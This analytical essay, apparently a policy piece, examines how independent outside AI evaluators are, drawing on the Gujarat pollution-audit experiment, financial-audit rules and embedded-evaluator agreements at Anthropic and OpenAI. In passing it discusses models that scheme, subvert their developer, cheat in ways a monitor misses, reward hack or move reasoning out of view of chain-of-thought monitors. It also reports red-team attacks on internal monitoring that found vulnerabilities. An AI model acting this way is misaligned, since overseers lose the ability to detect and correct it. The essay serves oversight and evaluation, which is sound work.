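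Manual checks corrected some of the errors. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the jailbreak failures and concluded that the grader had caused most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. They had no commercial reason to make this correction, which counts in favour of using rivals as evaluators. But an Anthropic employee would probably have noticed the problem sooner by recognising Claude's style of refusal.

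The exercise also showed that a rival's staff can help find questions a developer has neglected. OpenAI found value in Anthropic's unusual tests, including ones for whistleblowing and strange spiritual conversations, which covered areas OpenAI did not prioritise internally. Such tests can be useful even when the scores are hard to compare, and both companies warned against precise comparisons.

However, it was an easy test of rivals' independence, because all the models were already public and a bad result could not delay a launch. Each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, and they exchanged results beforehand to avoid misunderstandings. Nothing suggests that either softened its findings, but two companies that regularly tested each other would have a reason to be lenient and a shared interest in showing that the industry can check itself. Bowman and colleagues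 expect such exercises to be a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organisation, and suggest that publishing the test materials would work better on a large scale.

### When the developer's models do the work

Anthropic's half of the exercise relied on AI as well as people. A helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 played the user and invented the scenarios from 250 starting instructions. Claude then summarised and scored the conversations, and Anthropic's staff reviewed some by hand. This let Anthropic examine more than a thousand long conversations with each model, but something Claude tends to overlook could be missing from the scenarios, summaries and scores alike.

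The method worked worst on some of the most serious questions. In tests for strategic deception and self-preservation, the Claude agent often failed to set up the scenario as intended, and the Claude judge lost track of the consequences of the model's actions. Anthropic rightly chose not to publish scores for those tests, but an evaluator that needed scores to decide on a launch might have been tempted to keep them.

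A judge model can also favour its own work. Researchers call this self-preference, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists it alongside other known biases, such as favouring an answer because of its position or length. Measuring it is harder than it sounds, because a judge that gives its own answers high scores may simply write good answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore proposes comparing two scores for the same answers:

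self-preference = the judge's score for its own answers − a trusted score for those answers

Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8 out of 10 and a rival's answers 6. Comparing these averages would suggest a bias of 2 points. But if trusted graders give the judge's answers 7.5, the bias measured against their scores is only 0.5 points. This result is only as good as the trusted scores, so someone without a stake in the outcome still has to provide them.

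*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) applies a similar idea to medical questions, comparing each judge's ranking of its own answer with the rankings of a panel of other models. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the panel did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. The judges favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own, so using Claude Sonnet to grade Claude Opus would not avoid the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that extends the concern to models that merely behave similarly.

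Hiding the models' names did not reduce judges' self-preference, which was about 8% lower when they could see which model had written each answer. Judges apparently prefer a familiar style of answer whether or not they know which model wrote it. This weakens one of the protections in the 2025 exercise, where Claude usually could not see which model it was scoring.

The same bias did not necessarily decide Anthropic's results. Ranking medical answers is different from scoring misbehaviour, and the Claude judge often scored o3 as well as or better than Anthropic's best models. Any bias towards Claude was not strong enough to hide o3's strengths, though it could still have affected closer comparisons.

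Anthropic has since used its models to measure Claude's role in the company's research, a result in which it has a more direct interest. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. A rater that overvalues Claude's contribution would make both figures too high. A constant bias could not easily explain such a large rise, but a change in the rater or its instructions might. It is unclear which result would serve Anthropic better, because a high figure advertises Claude but also strengthens the case for slowing AI development. Outside researchers could check the result by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing Claude's ratings.

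### Who should do which task

The Oxford Martin memo offers criteria for deciding who should develop an evaluation. Those that depend on the risk include the expertise needed to understand it, whether the work involves classified information, how urgent the evaluation is, and how strongly the people developing the evaluation want to prevent the harm. The others, which depend on the method, are the access it requires, its cost, the technical skill involved, and how easily someone else could verify that the evaluation works.

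Thurnherr and colleagues use these criteria to find out who is able to do the work. Then they ask who among them would be quickest and who is independent enough given the severity of the risk. If a capable candidate's interests differ from the public's, they ask whether a public body could detect a faulty evaluation and how long that would take. They apply the method to three examples:

| Evaluation | Main considerations | Who should develop it |
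|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, tested with deep access | Severe harm, possible need for classified information | Government institutes |
| Whether a model helps people use public information towards such weapons, tested with human participants | Severe harm, scarce biological expertise, no need for secrets | Several outside groups with public funding, and possibly developers under a legal duty |
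| Whether a model helps with hacking, tested through black-box access | Severe harm, expertise available inside and outside government | Several outside groups with public funding, and possibly developers under a legal duty |

The memo allows developers a role even in evaluations of severe risks, if others can verify their work. Some of its authors work at organisations that might gain from public funding for evaluations, but the verification requirement is sound whoever receives the money. It also fits the evidence from Boeing, where the representatives had real expertise but the FAA had no good way of knowing what they had left out.

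The memo is about developing evaluations, not running them, though Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that the two can overlap. Applying the same test to the later stages suggests the following division of work:

| Task | What developer staff can safely do | What needs an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risks and the danger thresholds | Suggest risks they have noticed | The final choice, before anyone sees the results |
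| Providing the model and keeping it running | Nearly all of it | A check that the model is the right one |
| Routine tests during training | Run them and keep the full records | Repeats of a random sample |
| Elicitation | Share advice, tools and their best results | A separate attempt, with its own budget |
| Explaining odd results | Propose an explanation and evidence for it | The decision to discard or repeat a run |
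| Grading with the developer's AI models | A first pass | Blind grading of a random sample by people, or by several unrelated models |
| Concluding that a model is safe enough | Make the case for release | An independent judgment of that case |

Developer staff can do most of the labour under this arrangement, including much of the work that requires deep knowledge of the model. Outsiders make the decisions that are hardest to check afterwards. Anyone with access can repeat a test to see whether an engineer recorded the score correctly, but it is much harder to discover that the engineer stopped improving the prompts a week too early. Elicitation therefore needs a second attempt, while only a sample of the routine tests needs to be repeated.

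Urgency can justify letting the developer's own staff run a test. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability the night before a launch, its staff should test it immediately, and an outsider can repeat the work later. The outsider also needs enough skill to use its authority, because an evaluator who cannot tell a broken tool from a weak model will end up accepting the developer's explanation.

Developer staff also need a way to tell the outside evaluator about a problem without going through their managers. They should have a duty to report anything that could change the evaluator's conclusion, even if no specific rule covers it. Several Boeing representatives knew about the 10-second simulator test, and this duty would have required them to tell the FAA.

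## Who pays for and chooses the evaluator

An outside evaluator with no personal ties to a developer's staff can still depend on the developer for work. The developer usually decides which evaluator to invite, what to offer it and whether to invite it again. Pollution auditors, credit-rating agencies and accounting firms have long worked on similar terms, so there is better evidence from those fields than from AI about how this arrangement affects honesty.

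An evaluator that wants repeat business from a developer has a reason to soften its report, even if the developer never threatens it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC (2026): "Is my business going to dry up?" Suppose a developer commissions four audits a year at $450,000 each, or $5.4 million over three years. If a harsh report makes losing that client 10 percentage points more likely, publishing it costs the evaluator $540,000 on average, more than its fee for the audit. The evaluator would also struggle to replace the client, because only a few companies build frontier models.

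OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on the results of an assessment. This rules out the most direct kind of financial influence, but the evaluator may still worry that unfavorable findings would hurt its chances of getting another contract.

The power to choose matters even if every evaluator is honest, because honest evaluators differ in their methods and in how much evidence they need before they call a model dangerous. Suppose each of five evaluators has an independent 70% chance of clearing a model. A developer that picks one at random has a 30% chance of an unfavourable report. If it could consult all five and publish only the best report, the chance that none is favourable would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Developers can rarely do this, but they can read an evaluator's past reports and guess how strict it will be.

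### Why free access is also a form of payment

METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it acknowledges a similar pressure. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes a METR disclosure that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR uses the tokens it receives for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the companies also subsidise some of its ordinary work. OpenAI lists API credits as a form of compensation, so evaluators can mean different things by "unpaid".

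Dependence on access may be harder to escape than dependence on money. If one donor leaves, an evaluator can look for another, but only OpenAI can supply an unreleased OpenAI model. An evaluator that loses its access may also find it harder to attract donors, who presumably support it partly because it can see things they can't. If the evaluator paid for its tokens, the subsidy would end, but it would still depend on the developer for access. A contract that guaranteed access to the developer's next several models would help more, since the developer could not respond to one bad report by withholding the next model.

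### The Gujarat pollution audits

The best evidence on whether different terms would help comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the regulator. To keep auditors honest, the regulator certified them and could strike them off for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly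 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued as before. The new rules had four parts:

- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
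- **Central payment:** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee was still 45,000.

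To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated a gap for each pollutant:

gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the back-check readings

They averaged the gaps for water pollutants and for air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the auditor matched the back-checks, and a negative score meant it reported too little pollution.

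Under the old rules, false reporting was common. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles in the air, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. They reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, but only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. The auditors were apparently making up figures low enough to comply but not so low that they looked suspicious.

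The new rules removed most of the gap between the audits and the back-checks:

| Difference between audits and back-checks | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings reported as within the limit | 28.8 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
| Extra readings reported at 75–100% of the limit | 27.0 percentage points | 8.5 percentage points |
| Average under-reporting | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

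False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its reports under the new rules were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit. The same firms were much more honest when the plant did not hire them, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the scheme. This is a good reason to examine the terms on which an evaluator is hired as well as its reputation.

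About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. These plants risked the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported honestly. When readings were more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off a plant's utilities, compared with under 10% when readings were less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the average effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly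 halves the estimated effect.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, offer some clues. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and back-checkers might start colluding if the system became permanent.

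### Which parts AI could copy

Back-checks would be the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests without the first knowing which. If the first evaluator misreported five results, the second would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of checking at least one of them, rising to 89% for ten. AI models are also easier to recheck than factories, because a developer can store a checkpoint and let someone test exactly the same model later, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day.

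AI evaluation methods are less settled than the standard procedures Gujarat's pollution auditors had for measuring each pollutant. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. A back-check would therefore need to follow the first evaluator's written method, and someone else would have to judge whether that method was sensible. For the same reason, paying evaluators for accuracy is much harder to copy. An evaluator that earned a bonus for matching a second team might learn to share that team's assumptions.

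Central payment is fairly simple. The body running the fund would have to set the fee high enough to cover careful work, including the staff needed to try several ways of eliciting a dangerous ability. The low prices in Gujarat were a sign that nobody was doing the job properly, and an unusually cheap or quick AI evaluation should raise the same suspicion.

Random assignment is possible for AI evaluation but would need changes. In the first year, Gujarat had 42 firms that could do broadly the same work. There are far fewer frontier AI evaluators, and they specialise, so a random draw might send a biology group to test a model for deception. An assigning body could instead draw from a shortlist of qualified groups in each field. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of effort. Longer assignments would suit AI, since an evaluator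 may need months to understand a developer's internal systems.

An AI developer would also need a reason to care about the findings. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down. More honest reports might change very little at an AI company if nobody acts on them.

### Rules for financial auditors

Accounting reformers in the United States let companies continue to pay their own auditors but restricted the relationship in other ways. The best-known case behind these reforms was Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, and Andersen could have lost both sources of income by auditing honestly.

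The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 and related rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) address several parts of this problem:

| Rule for auditors of listed US companies | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| The lead partner must leave the audit after five years | Friendship and habit weakening the auditor's scepticism |
| The audit firm may not provide certain other services, such as bookkeeping or designing financial systems | An auditor checking its own work or protecting a larger contract |
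| Independent directors, not executives, hire and oversee the auditor | Managers choosing who examines them |
| The firm and staff who work on the audit may not own shares in the client | An auditor losing money when it reports bad news |
| A separate board inspects audit firms and can punish them | Poor work going unnoticed |

These rules can reduce the pressure, but the audit firm still wants to keep the client. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen supported requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, not only partners, but the reform left this out. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that changing firms would not have been enough. Auditors there were already limited to three years with each plant and still lied, probably because the next plant also preferred a lenient auditor.

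Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Partner rotation would be difficult for AI evaluators because a small group may have only one or two people who know a particular developer's systems well. METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. The limits on other services would be much easier to adopt, and one current arrangement shows why they may be needed.

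### Accenture, METR and the commercial evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, so Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it. But Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's AI tools to other businesses. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies have a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

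NPR found that the companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict, which is a serious one. If Faculty publishes something that makes businesses nervous about Claude, Accenture may sell less consulting. SEC rules generally bar an audit firm from having a direct business relationship with a client, beyond buying the client's products as an ordinary customer. If Accenture were Anthropic's financial auditor, their joint business group would very probably break that rule. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

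In Anthropic's defence, it was open about paying Accenture. It said that the work was important and urgent, that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has enough other business to survive without the evaluation fee, but this does little to protect its independence if the joint venture is worth more to it than the fee.

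METR relies on donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. The figures are not directly comparable, because some of the new money may be spread over several years. Even so, METR can probably afford to turn down a developer's money. It accepted no payment for its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic.

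CNBC does not name METR's donors. Their identities matter because someone who owns a large part of a developer could lose money from an unfavorable report, whether they fund the evaluator through a contract or a gift. Some prominent funders of AI safety research have also invested in AI companies. For example, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Employees of AI companies may also become major donors as their shares rise in value. None of this shows that METR's donors have such a stake, but METR could address the question by listing its large donors and their holdings in the companies it evaluates.

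Other evaluators sell their services. Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors will expect growth, but this is less worrying if much of its revenue comes from businesses deciding which model to buy, because those customers want accurate results. An evaluator that sells mainly to developers lacks this incentive to be accurate.

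In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's promise to give Apollo the tools and computing power it needs for independent testing. This is reasonable, since a nonprofit could struggle to buy that much computing power, but it also lets OpenAI influence the size of Apollo's tests unless the agreement fixes the amount of computing power in advance.

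### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for the test itself. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, most of which it kept private. OpenAI had funded the work, but Epoch AI did not say so publicly until 20 December, the same day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, far more than any earlier model.

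OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know OpenAI was involved. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

Epoch admitted that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors about the funding. It explained who owned the problems, promised to be more open in future, and began setting aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. The model and the set of problems had both changed since December, so the lower score does not prove that OpenAI had trained on the answers. But outsiders had no good way to rule this out, and disclosing the funding earlier would not have changed that. Withholding solutions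 was the more useful reform because it limited what OpenAI could do with its access.

### AEF-1, Frontier AI Auditing and shares

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations and lists questions about those conditions and about conflicts of interest. Several evaluators have adopted it and publish their answers.

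SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, used AEF-1 to describe its evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, but SecureBio got four, so SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. Readers of the disclosure can see how rushed the evaluation was, but SecureBio still accepted the terms, which suggests that a voluntary minimum has little force when the developer can find another evaluator or do without one.

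Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes stricter rules on conflicts of interest. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

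Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms, to enforce quality standards. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Until such a body exists, an evaluator that breaks a voluntary rule risks little except its reputation.

Evaluators may own shares in the developers they test, because many used to work for AI developers, which often pay staff partly in equity. Scripps News reported in November that Anthropic planned to go public later that month. A former employee with $2 million of Anthropic shares would lose $100,000 if a bad report lowered the price by 5%. Financial auditors would have to sell such shares or stay off the audit, and AI evaluators could adopt the same rule for everyone who runs the tests, writes the report or manages those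 people. The rule should also cover options and promised shares. It could allow small holdings through broad investment funds, since one company's share price has little effect on their value.

### Testing the remedies

Disclosure takes little effort, and every evaluator can start immediately. It lets readers treat a favourable report with more caution, and it would have spared Epoch much of the criticism over FrontierMath. But readers cannot easily work out how much a conflict has affected a particular result, so someone who knows that Anthropic pays Faculty may not know whether to trust its findings 10% less or 50% less. Disclosure also leaves the evaluator's incentives almost unchanged, so it works best as a minimum.

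Recusal removes a person with a conflict of interest from the relevant decisions. It suits conflicts that affect one person, such as an evaluator whose partner works at OpenAI, and ARC Prize already uses it. It is much less useful when the whole organisation has the conflict. Everyone at METR benefits from its access to unreleased models, and Accenture cannot recuse itself from its own partnership with Anthropic. Small evaluators may also run out of qualified people when some are recused.

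A simpler change is to pay in advance. In 2008, the credit-rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge upfront, so they would receive a fee even if the client disliked the rating. An AI developer could pay the full fee, and guarantee the computing power, before the first test. The evaluator would then not risk losing either on that contract by reporting bad results, although it might still worry about losing future contracts.

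A pooled fund would weaken the link between the developer and the evaluator's income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers contribute to a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the initial money. According to the proposal, philanthropy has helped so far but is too unpredictable to support a large system.

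The frontier industry may be too small for a voluntary pool to provide much protection. If four developers contributed equally, one that objected to a report could leave and take away a quarter of the money. The developers would also share an interest in lenient evaluators, and the Frontier Model Forum is their own industry body. The fund would be safer if contributions were fixed for several years and the developers did not appoint its board. A compulsory levy would be safer still. The board that inspects American accounting firms already gets most of its money from fees that listed companies must pay.

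If developers can still choose which evaluators a pooled fund pays, evaluators will still compete to please them. Having a third body assign evaluators addresses this, and together with central payment it is the closest match to what worked in Gujarat. The policy nonprofit Fathom proposes that governments license evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might start "rubber-stamping" to keep their clients. Licensing could remove incompetent evaluators, but it is not a substitute for assignment by a third body, because Gujarat's auditors had licences too, and the regulator's power to revoke them had not kept the auditors honest.

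The body that assigns evaluators would have considerable power, and developers might lobby it or object to evaluators they distrust. It could let a developer reject an evaluator for a specific reason, such as a security failure or work for a direct competitor, and publish the number of rejections. If a developer had an unlimited right to reject, it could keep rejecting evaluators until it was assigned one it wanted.

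Public funding frees an evaluator from depending on developers or private donors, but a government has its own interests. It may want to promote its AI companies or buy their products, and it can cut the evaluator's budget after an embarrassing report. Public funding also doesn't guarantee access. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, depends on developers' goodwill. A publicly funded evaluator would be in a much stronger position if developers had a legal duty to give it access.

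## Evaluators who work inside the company

OpenAI and Anthropic had no legal duty to give outsiders access, so in autumn 2026 they decided how much to allow. Both promised to accept embedded evaluators, which are outside organizations whose staff work on the developer's premises and use its internal systems. An embedded evaluator can test a model in the ordinary way and may also be able to study how the company trained the model, what the model does inside the company, what employees know about it and how managers decide that it is safe.

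### What a remote test leaves out

A remote evaluator usually sees a finished model, or a few checkpoints chosen by the developer, which makes some questions about training very hard to answer. Suppose a model cheats on its tasks early in training, and the developer penalises it whenever a monitor detects the cheating. By the end, the model may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses. An evaluator who tests only the final version could get the same score in both cases. An evaluator with the training records could see which behaviour the developer penalised, then test checkpoints from before and after the penalties began to find out whether the cheating stopped or only changed form.

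The essay *we need 3rd party training run assessments* applies similar reasoning to scheming, in which a model secretly works towards goals its developer did not intend. The developer's staff are already short of time, and if scheming is hard to observe in the final model, they may have no product reason to look for it. Even if they looked thoroughly, the developer would struggle to convince outsiders, because a claim such as "no checkpoint was gaming its training" rests on confidential evidence. Outsiders can trust the claim only if someone independent has seen that evidence.

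Developers also use internal models that the public cannot access. On 5 November, METR published a review of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. An observer with only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding recent internal models made that much harder to defend. It also raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, a small change compared with the uncertainty. The result surprised some METR staff, who had not expected much acceleration. They had been working on the investigation for months, so it did not result simply from the agreement Anthropic announced in October.

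Some of the most important safeguards exist only inside the company. A developer may use monitors to watch its own AI agents as they write code or run experiments, and an evaluator with only an API account cannot test those monitors. METR sent one staff member to attack part of Anthropic's internal monitoring for three weeks. Later, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

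Employees can explain why a company made a decision and point out problems that an outsider would not think to look for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that staff "help you find your blind spots." Without employees' help, an evaluator could miss something like the simulator test that several of Boeing's representatives knew about but the FAA did not.

A short visit may not be enough to use this access well. Two METR employees and one from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that they had two days on site at first, then four more after two further invitations. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The three investigators had at most 18 person-days on site. Apollo Research plans to send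 six people to OpenAI for four months, who could put in about 500 person-days if they all work full time.

### The pledges and the open letter

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies bring in outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. On 12 September, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised that his company would also bring in outside evaluators and give them "employee-like access". Critics later used that phrase as their main standard for judging OpenAI's agreements.

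The open letter from a group of evaluators also set conditions for embedding. One is the rule against other significant business with the developer, which Accenture would have trouble meeting. METR, which takes no payment for its assessments, fits that rule better. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR also tries to reduce conflicts and discloses in its reports any that remain.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR in mid-October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic withheld customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encouraged its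 staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

The exclusion of model architecture could matter more than it seems. If a new design moved more of a model's reasoning from text into its internal activations, monitors that read the chain of thought would miss more of it. An evaluator would want to know about such a change, but the developer would probably consider it one of its most valuable secrets.

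METR's access is the highest of three levels that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations, and those at the middle level receive more information. SecureBio is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterward. NDTV reports that Anthropic's partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage and involve more limited access, so not all of them yet provide the pledged employee-like access.

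OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It called them a first phase and linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give evaluators access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation.

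### What each evaluator may see and do

The first table compares the length of each assessment, the size of the team, and what the evaluator can examine and test.

| Agreement | Length | Team | Models and records | Its own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Not reported | Six | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk teams, with the three exclusions above | Independent assessment of models and safety practices |
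| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Four months | Six | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of training interventions, test results and behaviour flagged by monitors | Yes, with tools and computing power from OpenAI |
| OpenAI and METR | Not reported | Not reported | Checkpoints, recorded runs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Yes, within that run, and METR sets the priorities |
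| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Not reported | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw chains of thought, plus selected alignment tests, many past transcripts and safety case documents | Yes, using some of its own tools and tests on those models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Not reported | Not reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Analysis of model internals on Goodfire's own platform |

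Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try tasks and rewarding good results. A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Apollo has the broadest question of the four evaluators at OpenAI. It will study subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, and will examine four claims, which thezvi quotes from OpenAI's announcement:

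- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and attacks by testers do not bring it out.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning that leads to subversion would be detectable.

These claims depend on each other. If a model could plan subversion without leaving any trace in its reasoning, a clean record of internal use would prove little. Apollo therefore needs good evidence that such planning would be detectable before it can put much weight on the absence of known attempts. Access to training data helps in assessing the claim about incentives, which tests of the finished model can address only indirectly.

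METR has a narrower subject but considerable freedom over method. Within the chosen training run, it can decide what to look for and change its approach as it learns more, subject to the access, resources and safety arrangements it has agreed with OpenAI. The two have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not agreed on its scope.

Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to check alignment after the main stage of training. It wants to find out how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Examining the tests can be more useful than producing another set of scores, because OpenAI will reuse them on later models, and a blind spot in a test could affect every model checked with it.

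Goodfire's role is closest to a contractor's. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which counts in favour of its independence. But work that mainly helps a developer improve its models is a weak basis for assuring the public that those models are safe, even if Goodfire does it very well.

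### OpenAI's control over people and access

The independence of on-site evaluators also depends on who chooses them, whom they can question and what they can do when the developer refuses a request. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of such terms at OpenAI.

| Agreement | Who approves the evaluator's staff | Whom they may talk to | What happens if the developer refuses access |
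|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Not reported | Anthropic encourages its employees to share information | METR will describe the limits on its access in its report |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Not reported | Employees whom OpenAI has approved, and others if OpenAI agrees | OpenAI may cite technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and Apollo will list the questions it could not assess |
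| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Transluce can appeal to executives and to a board committee, and will publish what OpenAI declined |

OpenAI and Transluce agree on the scope, access and safety arrangements before work begins. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. OpenAI would face some public criticism for an unreasonable refusal, although readers may find it hard to judge how important a record is from only a short description.

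OpenAI supplies the devices, infrastructure and computing power on site, along with a temporary workspace. This helps security, because an evaluator that keeps everything on the developer's devices has less that attackers could steal from its own systems. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure, although it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

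The disadvantage is that the owner of a device can usually monitor it. If OpenAI's alignment staff could see which transcripts Transluce opened and which searches it ran, they could work out what Transluce suspected before it was ready to discuss it. A sensible rule would let a security team keep the logs but bar anyone whose work is under review from reading them without a specific security reason.

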